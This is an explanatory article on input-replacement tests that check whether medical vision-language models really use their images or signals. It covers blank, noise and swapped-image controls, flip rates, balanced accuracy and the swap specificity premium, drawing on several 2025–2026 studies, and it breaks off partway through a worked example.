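# Input-replacement tests for checking whether a medical multimodal model uses its image or signal

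## What an input-replacement test does

An input-replacement test checks whether a medical AI model uses the image or recording that accompanies a question. The tester changes only the image or recording and compares the model's answers. Suppose a model receives a chest X-ray of a patient with pneumothorax (air between the lung and the chest wall) and correctly answers "Yes" to the question "Is pneumothorax present?" A model that answers "Yes" to every question, or to every question that names pneumothorax, would give the same correct answer without using the X-ray.

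In *Answers of vision-language models persist after lesions are erased from medical images*, Gurram, Challagulla and colleagues (2026) argue that a right answer on an ordinary test, where nobody varies the image, cannot logically show that the image contributed to it. Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage*, trained a small text-only language model on the public questions of ReXVQA, a large chest X-ray benchmark, with the images removed. Its score could not reflect skill at reading X-rays, yet on held-out questions it beat every frontier model in the comparison and beat the radiologists by more than 10% on average.

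### Models, questions and answer keys

A vision-language model takes an image and text and produces text. An image encoder turns the image into lists of numbers, which a language model processes together with the text. A signal-language model does the same with a physiological recording such as an electrocardiogram (ECG), which traces the heart's electrical activity. For example, the model in *ECG-LLM* (2026) takes five seconds of a 12-lead ECG and a question, and writes a free-text answer.

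*PulseLM* (2026) describes how to connect a signal encoder to a language model, using the pulse wave that an optical sensor records at the skin. The encoder compresses ten seconds of waveform into 512 numbers. A linear layer converts these into the format the language model uses for words, and the result goes in front of the question as one extra token (the unit in which a language model processes text). The language model therefore receives a whole sentence of question but only one token of signal, and it can write a fluent answer whatever that token contains.

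Most tests use yes-or-no or multiple-choice questions, because a program can score them. For the large chest radiograph collections, the right answers come from software that processes the radiologists' written reports. *CheXpert* (2019) describes one such labeler. It finds phrases in the report's summary that mention any of 14 observations, classifies each mention (one possible class is "uncertain"), and merges the mentions into one label per observation. "Heart size is stable" is a typical uncertain case, since a stable size may or may not be normal. According to *CheXbert* (2020), the same labeler processed the reports for 224,316 CheXpert images and 377,110 images from a second collection, MIMIC-CXR.

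These labels are often wrong by a radiologist's standard. *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points to substantial false-positive and false-negative rates for findings such as consolidation, where fluid or other material fills the air spaces of the lung. These errors carry over to any test that uses the labels to choose replacement images. If a replacement image is mislabeled, the model's original answer may still be correct.

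### Question-text shortcuts

A question-text shortcut is a way to get the right answer from the question or its answer options, without using the image or signal. Some questions need only a knowledge of anatomy. *RadImageNet-VQA* (2025) collects examples from VQA-RAD and SLAKE, two standard sets of radiology questions, including one that asks which organ is part of the urinary system. Other shortcuts rely on base rates. When asked what disease the right lung shows, a model can answer "pneumonia" for every patient and sometimes be right. Naming a finding in a yes-or-no question also hints at the answer if people mostly ask about findings that are present.

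Clinical history reveals more about the answer. *The Illusion of Readiness* (Gu, Fu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of productive cough with fever, which is associated with pneumonia in training text, so a model can reach the diagnosis without any radiologic feature. The wording of the answer options also reveals the correct one in some questions. *MedQA-MM* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports hundreds of multiple-choice questions whose correct option was longer or more specific than all the wrong ones, a pattern test-wise students recognize.

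Ordinary training does little to discourage a model from ignoring the image, and *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) gives a formal reason. Without the image, a model can at best learn p(a | q), the probability of answer a given question q. If the image adds very little to that prediction across the training data, this text-only solution has almost the lowest possible training error, and more data of the same kind cannot distinguish it from a model that uses the image. The language half of the model also starts out heavily pretrained, so it is easier to improve the model's use of text than its use of the image. How much the image adds depends heavily on the questions. Across the paper's ten domains, it raised accuracy by between 1.2 and 77.3 percentage points.

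### The replacements

The table gives the answer each kind of model should produce if it answered the original question correctly. The question is the same in every row.

| Replacement | What changes | What else stays fixed | Model that uses the input | Model that answers from the text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removal, nothing in its place | No image or signal arrives | Nothing | Declines, or falls back on a default | Same answer |
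| Removal, blank | A uniform image or an all-zero signal arrives | Input format | Declines, or falls back on a default | Same answer |
| Removal, noise | Random values arrive | Input format | Declines, or falls back on a default | Same answer |
| Random swap | Another patient's input, whatever its label | Type of input | Answer that fits the new patient, changed or not | Same answer |
| Same-label swap | Another patient's input | Correct answer | Same answer | Same answer |
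| Opposite-label swap | Another patient's input, and with it the correct answer | Type of input | Reversed answer | Same answer |
| Local edit | The finding, which the tester erases | Patient and the rest of the image | "Yes" becomes "No" | Same answer |

The test is possible because the last column is the same in every row. The fourth column does not always differ from it. Under a same-label swap, both models should keep their answers, so that row can distinguish them only when combined with another row. Under removal, a model that uses its input should say that something is missing, but many models answer anyway, and the result then depends on their default answer.

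Research groups run these tests differently. Zafar, Murali and Vashist (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, use a plain grey square as the blank and draw the images for random swaps from the same benchmark. For ECGs, *ELF* (2026) compares Gaussian noise of the same shape as the recording, an array of zeros, and the question alone. Gu and colleagues adapt the opposite-label swap to multiple-choice questions by substituting an image that fits one of the wrong options. Local edits test grounding, which is whether an answer depends on the part of the input that shows the finding. They need a control, because a model might react to traces of the editing. Gurram and colleagues make the same alteration elsewhere in the same image, leaving the finding intact, so the answer should stay "Yes".

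### The scores

Take 200 yes-or-no questions about various findings, with "Yes" correct for 120 and "No" for 80.

- Chance level is the expected score of random guessing among the allowed answers: 1/2 = 50% here, and 1/5 = 20% with five options.
- A constant answer is the same answer to every question. "Yes" throughout scores 120/200 = 60%.
- A text-only control is a model that receives only the question. If it gets 124 right, it scores 124/200 = 62%, a little above the constant answer because it has picked up which findings are common.
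- Balanced accuracy is the mean of the accuracy on cases with the finding and on cases without it. A model that is right on 90 of the 120 and 40 of the 80 has an accuracy of 130/200 = 65% and a balanced accuracy of (75% + 50%)/2 = 62.5%. A constant answer gets (100% + 0%)/2 = 50%.
- The flip rate is the share of answers that change when the tester replaces the input. If 50 answers change, it is 50/200 = 25%.

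The 65% looks good compared with chance but poor compared with the text-only control. A model can also score below chance. On 175 five-option questions that clinicians had judged to need the image, Gu and colleagues found that GPT-4o scored 3.4% without it, far below the 20% expected by chance, because it frequently declined to answer.

Balanced accuracy can show that a model uses its images if testers ask it the same question, word for word, about patients with and without the finding. A text-only model can't average better than 50% on such a test, so a score clearly above that means the images affected some of the answers. Testers can't tell from the score which answers were affected, or what in the images affected them.

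Flip rates with different denominators aren't comparable. Zafar and colleagues calculate theirs over all answers, while Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, mainly calculate theirs over answers that were correct on the original radiograph.

Accuracy and flip rate can also give different impressions of the same experiment. In *Rethinking Closed-Ended Medical VLM Evaluation*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) averaged yes-or-no results over 21 pairings of model and dataset. Accuracy was 76.2% with the real image, 54.4% with text alone, 54.0% with a black image and 56.0% with a random swap. The three replacements gave similar accuracy but different answers, with "yes" making up about half of the answers with text alone and about 30% with a black or swapped image. Under the random swap, 61.9% of answers stayed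 the same, a flip rate of 38.1%. Wu and colleagues interpret this as persistence, and some of it surely is, but even two unrelated sets of answers with those shares of "yes" would agree roughly half the time.

### Origins in general visual question answering

Questions that give away their answers were a problem before medical chatbots. *VQA* (Agrawal, Lu and colleagues, 2015) defined visual question answering as the task of answering an ordinary-language question about an image. *Making the V in VQA Matter* (Goyal, Khot and colleagues, 2016) measured how often the answers in that dataset could be guessed from the questions alone. "Tennis" was correct for 41% of the questions beginning "What sport is", and "yes" was correct for 87% of those beginning "Do you see a". This was partly because people had written the questions while looking at the images, so they asked about a clock tower only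 when there was one.

Goyal and colleagues' remedy was a forerunner of the opposite-label swap. For each question, they showed workers 24 images similar to the original and had them pick one for which the question still made sense but had a different answer. Balancing "yes" and "no" answers across the whole dataset would not have been enough, because the wording of individual questions would still have predicted their answers. Questions beginning "Is there a clock", for example, had the answer "yes" 98% of the time. The strongest model they tested, trained on the old data, fell from 60.4% accuracy on the old test questions to 54.2% on the paired ones. A language-only baseline fell by about as much, from 48.2% to 41.4%, which suggests that most of the accuracy the stronger model lost had come from the text.

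Agrawal, Batra and colleagues (2017), in *Don't Just Assume; Look and Answer*, reshuffled the data instead, so that answers common in training became uncommon in the test. For example, if most things in the training questions were white, many in the test were black. One widely used model's score dropped from 52.0% to 25.0%. Both designs rebuild the dataset and compare overall scores, whereas an input-replacement test compares two answers to the same question.

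Medical question sets adopted the same format and have the same weakness. Their questions often repeat templates (*Ask4VG*, 2026), so models can easily learn regularities between question and answer. By 2023, researchers had built a medical version of the reshuffled split and were training models on counterfactual examples to weaken the language priors (*Polish Medical Visual Question Answering*, 2026).

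### Why heatmaps do not settle it

An appealing alternative is to inspect where in the image the model's processing concentrates. Attention maps plot the weight a model's internal layers give each part of the image, while saliency maps use other methods to estimate which parts influenced the output. Both produce a coloured overlay, and it is reassuring when the model reports an enlarged heart and the overlay highlights the heart.

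Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026), in *Attention Without Grounding*, tested whether attention maps mark the image regions that affect a model's answer. They divided chest radiographs into a 16-by-16 grid, greyed out one patch at a time, and recorded how far the model's preference for its answer fell. They then compared the resulting map of influential patches with the attention map. For versions of the medical model MedGemma, the rank correlation was slightly negative, between −0.05 and −0.17. For another model, LLaVA-RAD, it was +0.14, but that model gave the same answer without the image 99.1% of the time, so there were almost no influential patches for the attention map to match. On a second dataset, the MedGemma correlations were slightly positive, at about 0.06. The cautious conclusion is that the two maps are largely unrelated, rather than that attention avoids the important regions.

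On general images, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Seeing but Not Believing*, found nearly the reverse, with the deeper layers attending to the right evidence even when the final answer was wrong. The two studies differ on where attention goes, but attention to a region does not establish in either study that the answer depended on it. For their reference measure, Sadanandan and Behzadan hid a patch and checked what happened to the answer, which is already a small input-replacement test. Written explanations are no better as evidence, since Asadi and colleagues obtained confident, detailed descriptions of medical images that they had never supplied.

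### Four views of which replacement is informative

One view is that removing the input or swapping it at random is enough, because an answer that stays the same cannot have depended on the image. Zafar and colleagues largely work this way. Lotfinia and colleagues hold that the replacement must have a known label, so that the tester knows in advance whether the answer should change. Gurram and colleagues hold that only the finding should change, because swapping the whole image changes everything else in it too. Wang and colleagues argue that the problem lies in the questions. When the wording gives away the answer, the score combines answers reached in different ways, so they recommend repairing or removing such questions.

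Published studies emphasize different approaches and often combine them. Lotfinia and colleagues also test with the radiograph removed or partly blacked out, Gurram and colleagues include a blank image, and Wang and colleagues run their questions without images.

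## The view that removing the input is test enough

Removing the input requires less information than swapping or editing it, because the tester marks the new answer against the same answer key. A tester needs a label for every radiograph to swap in one with the opposite label, and needs to know where a finding is to erase it. Removal works on any benchmark and on any model that accepts questions, including commercial models that outsiders can't inspect.

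*Polish Medical Visual Question Answering* takes its questions from the exams that Polish doctors and dentists sit to qualify as specialists. The 286 questions with visual material include 95 physiological traces, 32 explanatory diagrams and 20 tables. A table of test results has no obvious opposite to replace it with, but it is easy to leave out.

If a model scores as well without the image as with it, it did not need the image to get that score. Cohere Labs Community's *When AI Doctors "See" What Isn't There*, a plain-language account of the work by Zafar and colleagues, treats stable accuracy across real, missing and mismatched images as the sign of a text shortcut. A score that falls without the image but stays well above chance can also be informative. Gu and colleagues chose their 175 image-dependent questions so that the text held no clues, and some consist of little more than "What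 is the diagnosis?" GPT-5 got 66.3% of them right with the images and 37.7% without. Guessing would get 20%, so the other 17.7 points did not come from the images.

### Real, blank and shuffled images

Zafar and colleagues set out to explain an odd result from earlier work, in which training a vision-language model on text-only medical questions sometimes raised its scores on image benchmarks as much as or more than training it on images did. They tested three versions of one open model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, one with no medical training and two trained by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. In this method, the model writes out its reasoning and an answer, a program checks the answer against the key, and training makes outputs with correct answers more likely. One of the two was trained on about 23,000 medical questions without images, and the other on questions with images from the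 PMC-VQA collection. Because the reward depends only on the final answer, a correct guess based on the question's wording gets the same reward as a correct answer based on a careful reading of the image.

Each version answered 100 questions from each of four benchmarks: PathVQA (microscope slides), PMC-VQA (medical images of many kinds), SLAKE and VQA-RAD (both radiology). It answered every question with the real image, with a grey square and with a random swap, which Zafar and colleagues call "shuffled". They use the swap in much the same way as a removal, as an image that should be no help. They then calculate three main scores:

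- Visual Reliance Score (VRS) = accuracy(real) − accuracy(shuffled)
- Image Sensitivity (IS) = share of questions for which answer(real) ≠ answer(shuffled)
- Hallucinated Visual Reasoning Rate (HVRR) = share of questions for which the reasoning makes a visual claim and answer(real) = answer(shuffled)

IS is a flip rate. To calculate HVRR, a program searches the model's written reasoning for observational words, such as "visible", "left" or "irregular", and ignores phrases that repeat the question.

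One example pairs the question "Is the liver normal?" with a CT scan of the abdomen. Given this scan, both trained versions described the liver and called it normal. When shuffling replaced the scan with a chest X-ray, the image-trained version responded that a chest X-ray is the wrong way to examine a liver and that it could not answer the question. The text-trained version gave the same caution about the X-ray, but then described a liver of normal size and shape and again called it normal.

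Suppose "yes" is the right answer for the CT scan. The image-trained version answered correctly with the real image but not with the shuffled one, so the question adds 1 to its VRS total and 1 to its IS total. The text-trained version gave the same answer with both images, so the question adds nothing to its VRS or IS total, but it adds 1 to its HVRR total if the program counts the description of the liver as a visual claim. Each score is its total divided by the number of questions.

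The table gives the results in percent. With 100 questions per benchmark, each point is one question.

| Benchmark | Version of the model | Accuracy, real image | Accuracy, blank | Accuracy, shuffled | Answers changed by shuffling (IS) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PathVQA | Untrained | 62 | 48 | 62 | 42 |
| PathVQA | Text-trained | 56 | 52 | 65 | 46 |
| PathVQA | Image-trained | 60 | 48 | 56 | 32 |
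| PMC-VQA | Untrained | 50 | 29 | 25 | 63 |
| PMC-VQA | Text-trained | 44 | 30 | 25 | 65 |
| PMC-VQA | Image-trained | 57 | 48 | 44 | 55 |
| SLAKE | Untrained | 60 | 53 | 43 | 45 |
| SLAKE | Text-trained | 62 | 46 | 44 | 47 |
| SLAKE | Image-trained | 55 | 45 | 49 | 43 |
| VQA-RAD | Untrained | 54 | 44 | 45 | 43 |
| VQA-RAD | Text-trained | 63 | 51 | 49 | 42 |
| VQA-RAD | Image-trained | 63 | 44 | 46 | 29 |

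The PMC-VQA rows are the best evidence for this view. Training on questions from that collection raised accuracy by 7 points with the real image, from 50% to 57%, and by 19 points with a grey square, from 29% to 48%. Much of what the model learned evidently works without the image.

Zafar and colleagues put more weight on VQA-RAD. Both trained versions scored 63% there, and the text-trained one still scored 51% with blank images, which is 81% of its normal score. They call this definitive evidence that the benchmark lets models reach answers from text alone. They are probably right, but the 81% is little evidence about the effect of text-only training, because the untrained version also kept 81% of its score with blank images (44 of 54 points).

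They also found that VRS and IS moved in opposite directions on VQA-RAD. From the untrained to the image-trained version, VRS rose from 0.09 to 0.17 while IS fell from 43% to 29%. They interpret the fall in IS as a loss of visual dependence and the rise in VRS as misleading. But the image-trained version isn't obviously using images less, because although it changed fewer answers under shuffling, most of those changes were from right to wrong. VRS equals the share of answers that go from right to wrong under shuffling, minus the share that go from wrong to right. So per 100 questions, at least 17 of the image-trained version's 29 changes went from right to wrong, whereas the scores guarantee only 9 of 43 for the untrained version.

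On PathVQA, the text-trained version scored 65% with the wrong slides and 56% with the right ones. Cohere Labs Community describes the real image as having become a distraction, but 100 questions are too few to support that, because the 95% interval for this VRS runs from −0.21 to 0.05 and there may be no effect. The untrained version's result matters more for the general argument. It scored 62% with both the real and the shuffled slides, yet 42 of its 100 answers changed. A model can therefore depend heavily on the image and still score the same with the wrong one, if the changes that help and the changes that hurt cancel out.

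Averaged over the four benchmarks, HVRR was 38% for the untrained version, 40% for the text-trained one and 43% for the image-trained one. When the image-trained version made a visual claim, its answer stayed the same after the images were shuffled 61% of the time. Some of those claims were surely invented, but an unchanged answer can also be correct for both images, for example if both patients have a normal liver. HVRR counts both kinds of case as hallucinations.

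### The Italian exam questions

Zafar and colleagues took their approach from an earlier study that replaced images only with a blank. *Are Large Vision Language Models Truly Grounded in Medical Images?* (Felizzi, Riccomi and colleagues, 2025) used 60 five-option questions from the Italian state exam for doctors, all of which seemed to require the image. Each model answered each question ten times with the image and ten times with a blank placeholder. GPT-4o's accuracy fell 27.9 percentage points, from 83.2% to 55.3%. GPT-5-mini lost 8.5 points, Claude Sonnet 4.5 lost 5.6 and Gemini 2.0 Flash lost 2.4. Those three scored between 77% and 81% with the blank, above the 74.8% that human candidates averaged on the 2024 exam.

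All four models are now old, and the study is mainly of interest for how people have interpreted it. Felizzi and colleagues took GPT-4o's large fall in accuracy as the strongest sign of visual grounding and suggested models like it for work that demands strict visual interpretation. They also mention that the fall was largely due to GPT-4o refusing to answer. If a model refuses a share r of the questions, gets a share a of the rest right, and the tester marks refusals as wrong, its accuracy is (1 − r) × a. The other three models averaged about 79% with the blank. If GPT-4o were just as good at answering from the text, refusing 30% of the questions would be enough to bring it down to 55%. The fall would then measure how often it refuses to answer without an image, and GPT-4o could still be better or worse than the other three at using images when it has them.

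Two of their transcripts show that GPT-4o refused selectively. When the picture from an endoscopy was removed, it replied that it could not deduce anything from the image. But it correctly diagnosed seborrheic keratosis (a harmless growth) without the picture of the skin lesion, because the question described the patient's age and the lesion's size, color, texture and edges. A tester who drops refusals instead of marking them wrong keeps the skin question and loses the endoscopy question. The remaining questions can be answered from the text, so the fall shrinks or disappears. The way a tester counts refusals can therefore create a fall or hide one.

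The same model can also appear to depend on images on one benchmark but not on another. When Gu and colleagues removed the images from two sets of published case questions, GPT-4o lost 29.6 points on the *New England Journal of Medicine* questions and 1.0 point on the *JAMA* questions. Its drop was the largest of the six models on the first set and the smallest on the second. Part of that difference comes from the questions, and the drop alone isn't enough to determine how much.

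### Noise, a cat and a default answer

Lotfinia and colleagues make the main objection to removal and support it with experiments. They gave eight systems 1,852 yes-or-no questions about findings on chest radiographs, with "Yes" correct for 1,102 and "No" for 750. In one condition, they sent no image. In another, they replaced every radiograph with the same square of random noise, matched to the radiographs in average brightness and contrast. In a third, they replaced every radiograph with the same photograph of a cat.

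Separate tests with labeled replacement images had established that three of the multimodal models, Gemma-4-26B, Qwen3-VL-32B and MedGemma-1.5-4B, use radiographs. Given the noise or the cat, they answered "No" whenever they answered at all. They kept between 25% and 41% of their correct answers, the ones where "No" had been right. Their accuracy in these conditions equaled the share of answered questions whose correct answer was "No".

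A little algebra shows why this is a problem. Suppose "Yes" is correct for a share p of the questions, and a model without a usable image answers "Yes" at a rate d, whatever the correct answer is. Its expected accuracy is

d × p + (1 − d) × (1 − p).

If the default is always "No", then d = 0 and the accuracy is 1 − p, which is 750/1,852 = 40.5% on the full set. The set has two parts. In the first, "No" is correct for 750 of the 1,400 questions, so the default scores 53.6%. In the second, the finding is present in all 452 questions, so the default scores 0%. If a model got 70% right with real radiographs in both parts, removing them would lower its accuracy by 16 points in the first part and 70 in the second, although it behaves identically in both. The size of the fall depends on the answer key and the default, which are unrelated to how the model reads a radiograph.

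A model that defaults to one answer can also keep most of its correct answers when the radiograph is replaced. Mistral-Small-4-119B answered "No" to more than nine in ten of these questions even with the real radiograph, so it kept 87.1% of its correct answers with noise or the cat. The audit's one purely visual system shows more clearly that answers that stay correct without the radiograph need not come from the text. It consists of an image encoder and a separate simple classifier for each finding, and it never receives the question's wording. It answered "Yes" to 76.6% of the questions with noise and 84.0% with the cat, and kept about 65% of its correct answers each time.

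Refusals also complicated these results. Gemma-4-26B declined all 1,852 questions when it had no image, so there was no accuracy to report. It declined 45% when the image was replaced with noise and 86% when it was replaced with the cat, usually with the words "I cannot answer this question because there is no chest". Refusing is sensible, and a plain "No" is arguably also sensible when the question is whether a photograph of a cat shows a collapsed lung. The tester marks that "No" wrong only because the answer key is still based on the patient's original radiograph.

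### Inputs unlike anything in training

Noise, grey squares and cats are also unlike the images these models normally receive, so a model's answers may change because the input is unfamiliar rather than because the evidence is missing. Lotfinia and colleagues concede that, in their noise and photograph conditions, they can't tell a system that found no sign of disease from one that recognized the picture as something other than a radiograph. The purely visual system presumably did neither, since its classifiers had learned only to sort radiographs and something in the cat photograph produced a "Yes" for most findings.

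Whether a model treats an input as abnormal can depend on details that seem trivial. *Elicitation format changes zero-shot classification accuracy in a medical vision-language model* (2026) describes a model that sorts images of bowel tissue into nine classes. When asked for a score for each class, the model returned nine zeros for every uniform image, effectively a refusal. For random noise, it almost always returned ordinary-looking scores, which were right 11.1% of the time, or one in nine. When asked instead for the three most likely classes, it gave a well-formed answer even for the uniform image. With the first prompt, a tester would therefore have concluded that the model was cautious or that it guessed blindly, depending on whether they tried only the uniform image or only noise.

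Other models' behavior barely changes with the type of blank. In *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, a model answered 72.6% of the time when the image was black, 73.2% when it was white, 73.6% when it was noise and 74.6% when it was grey, differences well within the margin of error. Testers can't know in advance whether the type of blank will matter for the model they are testing.

### What removal still establishes

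None of this makes a fall in accuracy a valid measure of image use. Defenders of removal can make a more modest claim that holds up well, which is that the score without the image shows how well a model can do from the text alone. Default answers and refusals don't undermine this claim, as long as the score is clearly higher than a default could reach.

Felizzi, Causio and colleagues (2026), in *Conviction Without Evidence*, returned to the 60 Italian questions and sorted them by how one leading model answered in ten runs with the image and ten with a white placeholder. The model answered 38 questions correctly in every run, with and without the image. It got 4 right only with the image and 7 wrong both ways, and its answers to the other 11 varied. Always choosing the same letter would get about 12 of the 60 right, so a default answer can't explain the 38. Something in the wording, or in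 the model's memory of the exam, was enough to answer well over half of a set that people had picked because it seemed to need images. Sorting by question also reveals gains and losses that cancel out in an average, as they did in the PathVQA results.

This is a lower limit on how much a model can answer from the text alone, because a model that doesn't make full use of the text scores lower than it could. The wording of the prompt can affect the score. *Polish Medical Visual Question Answering* left images out without telling the models, because Asadi and colleagues had found that accuracy dropped markedly when they told models to guess without an image. The follow-up study told its model that it could abstain if the image was missing or unreadable. The model remarked on the blank in 35 of the 60 questions but still answered 29 of those, so few answers were lost in this case. To measure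 how much can be answered from the text, a tester should use the prompt that produces the most answers and count refusals separately.

Removing the image can show whether a model needs it, but a model may also use an image it doesn't need. Sometimes the patient's history and the radiograph are each enough for the diagnosis. A model that can work from either will score the same without the radiograph, even if it relied on the radiograph when it had one. The results on the 38 Italian questions therefore show that the model could do without those images, but not that it ignored them.

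Comparing several kinds of removal helps with the problem of strange inputs. With no image at all, Qwen3-VL-32B answered "Yes" to 30.5% of the chest questions that Lotfinia and colleagues asked and kept 64.3% of its correct answers. With noise, it never answered "Yes". Either result alone would suggest a fixed habit, but together they show that the model's default answer depends on what replaces the radiograph. Every answer LLaVA-Med-7B gave with the real radiographs was "Yes", and it kept all its correct answers with noise and with the cat. For a model like that, removal leads to the right conclusion with almost no effort.

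A removal test is much less reliable for showing that a model uses its image than for showing that it doesn't, because a model that detects a missing image can still report a lesion that has been erased from an intact one. Gurram and colleagues included a grey image as a control in their study of erased lesions, using 183 cases in which the correct answer for the original image was "yes". All nine models they compared with their own responded to every grey image with a request for a better image, a perfect result on a removal test. When only the lesion was erased, the same nine models still reported it in 42% to 57% of cases. The model that Gurram and colleagues had trained, MedScope-4B, responded less sensibly to the grey images, answering that the lesion was "absent" every time, but it reported an erased lesion in only 10.9% of cases.

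## The view that the replacement must carry a known label

Replacing the image with a grey square or a photograph of a cat shows what a model answers when it has no evidence. Lotfinia and colleagues argue that an opposite-label swap, which gives the model good evidence for a different answer, is more informative. The model still receives an ordinary chest radiograph, so it is less likely to refuse or give a default answer. Because the question is unchanged, a model that switches its answer must have responded to something in the image.

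A changed answer after one opposite-label swap proves little, because some models change their answers whenever the image changes, whatever the new image shows. The same-label swap measures this tendency, because the correct answer stays the same. If a model changes 20% of its answers under each swap, its answers vary with the image but don't depend on whether the finding is present. If it changes 20% under the same-label swap and 60% under the opposite-label swap, the extra 40 percentage points depend on something that differs between patients with the finding and patients without it.

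### The chest radiograph audit

Lotfinia and colleagues tested eight open-weight systems, which anyone can download and run. Five take a radiograph and a question. Gemma-4-26B, Qwen3-VL-32B and Mistral-Small-4-119B are general-purpose models, while MedGemma-1.5-4B and LLaVA-Med-7B are medical ones. Two more, MedGemma-27B-text and DeepSeek-R1-7B, are text-only controls. The eighth is a vision-only reference, the same system used in the noise and cat experiments, with RAD-DINO as its image encoder.

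The 1,852 questions about findings belong to a larger set of 2,548, all on radiographs from MIMIC-CXR. The 452 in which the finding is always present come from MS-CXR, a collection in which radiologists marked where each finding is. The other 1,400 use labels from MIMIC-CXR's reports. Of these, 1,300 cover 13 findings, with 50 patients who have each finding and 50 who don't, and 100 ask whether a normal radiograph shows any acute abnormality. The remaining 696 questions in the larger set ask whether a sentence from a report accurately describes the radiograph. The opposite-label swap excludes them because such a sentence has no opposite label.

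For each question about a finding, Lotfinia and colleagues drew one replacement with the same label and one with the opposite label, always from a different patient. They gave every system the same replacements. Refusals distorted the removal results but have little effect here, since counting every refusal or unusable output as a changed answer would move the results by at most 1.5 percentage points.

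### From two swaps to one score

The audit summarizes the swaps with three scores, all calculated from the questions that a system answered correctly with the original radiograph:

- Unrelated-image answer rate (UAR) = share of those correct answers that stay the same under the same-label swap
- Opposite-label flip rate (OFR) = share of those correct answers that change under the opposite-label swap
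- Swap specificity premium (SSP) = OFR − (100 − UAR)

The subtraction removes the changes that happen even when the label stays the same. MedGemma-1.5-4B kept 76.1% of its correct answers under the same-label swap, so it changed 23.9%. It changed 53.5% under the opposite-label swap, so its SSP is 53.5 − (100 − 76.1) = 29.6.

SSP also has a simpler meaning. Under the same-label swap, an answer that stays the same is correct for the new radiograph, because the label is the same. Under the opposite-label swap, an answer that changes is correct for the new radiograph, because there are only two possible answers. UAR and OFR are therefore both accuracies on replacement radiographs. If a system had n correct answers to begin with, it received 2n replacements, and exactly n of them show the finding, since each question brings one replacement with it and one without. Adding the two rates gives

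UAR + OFR = (correct answers on all 2n replacements) / n
= (correct on the n with the finding) / n + (correct on the n without it) / n
= sensitivity + specificity.

Sensitivity is the accuracy on patients who have the finding, and specificity is the accuracy on patients who don't. Subtracting 100% from both sides gives SSP = sensitivity + specificity − 100%, or sensitivity + specificity − 1 when they are written as fractions. Statisticians call this the Youden index.

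A model that has no access to the image scores 0. It gives the same answer to a question for both replacements. "Yes" is correct only for the patient with the finding, and "No" only for the patient without it, so either way half the answers are correct. Sensitivity and specificity then add up to 100%, which gives a score of 0. This holds even if the model answers "Yes" for some findings and "No" for others.

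The same algebra gives balanced accuracy = 50% + SSP/2, so SSP is balanced accuracy on a different scale. MedGemma-1.5-4B's SSP of 29.6 corresponds to a balanced accuracy of 64.8% on the replacement radiographs. If a benchmark already includes patients with and without the finding for each question, the swaps add little information beyond its ordinary balanced accuracy. They are much more useful for sets like MS-CXR, where every finding is present and balanced accuracy is undefined, because the tester supplies the missing patients without the finding.

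### Three categories

Lotfinia and colleagues fixed their categories before running the opposite-label swap. A system counts as using the image if its SSP is positive with a 95% confidence interval that excludes zero. It counts as ignoring the image if it changes no correct answer under either swap, based on at least 100 answers for each. Any other system counts as unstable.

The results are in percent, with SSP in percentage points. The last column comes from a repeat of the experiment on CheXpert.

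| System | Category | UAR | OFR | SSP | SSP on CheXpert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vision-only reference | Uses image | 82.3 | 59.5 | 41.8 | 51.5 |
| Gemma-4-26B | Uses image | 77.7 | 53.6 | 30.9 | 34.7 |
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | Uses image | 76.1 | 53.5 | 29.6 | 30.8 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | Uses image | 74.3 | 48.4 | 22.7 | 26.3 |
| Mistral-Small-4-119B | Unstable | 86.4 | 15.0 | 1.4 | 0.8 |
| LLaVA-Med-7B | Ignores image | 100.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
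| MedGemma-27B-text | Ignores image | 100.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | Ignores image | 100.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Gemma-4-26B's SSP differs slightly from the formula because it declined some questions, and SSP counts only those it answered all three times.

The two text-only controls had to score zero because they never receive an image. LLaVA-Med-7B's zero is informative because the model received every radiograph and still answered "Yes" to every question it answered. Other copies of the model may not behave this way. Lotfinia and colleagues ran a version converted to a different software format and did not compare it with the original, so they apply their categories only to the versions they tested.

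Mistral-Small-4-119B changed 15.0% of its correct answers when the label changed and 13.6% when it didn't. The difference of 1.4 points has a confidence interval from −1.0 to 3.9, so its answers may not depend on the label at all. A tester who looked only at accuracy after the opposite-label swap would have missed this, because Mistral got 59.6% right against the new labels, about the same as the weakest of the four image users, at 59.9%. But Mistral nearly always answers "No", which is correct for 1,102 of the 1,852 questions after that swap, so answering "No" every time would score 59.5%.

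Mistral may still use the image slightly. The audit also recorded each model's probability for "Yes". When a patient with a finding was compared with a patient without it, Mistral's probability was higher for the patient with the finding 56.9% of the time, while chance would give 50%. The figure was 52.7% for LLaVA-Med-7B and between 66.1% and 76.3% for the models that use the image. An image can therefore shift a model's probabilities slightly in the right direction without changing its one-word answers, and the swaps don't detect this.

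The CheXpert repeat used 1,380 questions about radiographs from another hospital. Every system fell into the same category as before, although this was guaranteed for the text-only controls. The five systems that changed any answers also ranked in the same order by OFR.

The size of the vision-only reference's lead is less trustworthy, because Lotfinia and colleagues fitted its classifiers on images that included more than 80% of the MIMIC replacement radiographs. On CheXpert, where they kept the original radiographs out of the fitting, its balanced accuracy was 68.7% on the originals and about 76% on the replacements. For Gemma-4-26B and MedGemma-1.5-4B, the two accuracies are within a percentage point of each other.

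### Why image users keep half of their correct answers

Under the opposite-label swap, the four image users kept between 40% and 52% of their originally correct answers, even though those answers were wrong for the new radiograph. A model that uses the radiograph every time can produce the same result, so these figures don't show that about half of the correct answers came from the wording of the question.

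Suppose a model reports pneumonia too often. It answers "Yes" for 90% of patients who have it but "No" for only 40% of those who don't. For 50 patients of each kind, it gives 45 correct "Yes" answers and 20 correct "No" answers.

- Under the same-label swap, it sees 45 new patients with pneumonia and answers "Yes" for 90% of them, or 40.5 on average. It also sees 20 new patients without pneumonia and answers "No" for 40% of them, or 8. UAR is 48.5/65 = 74.6%.
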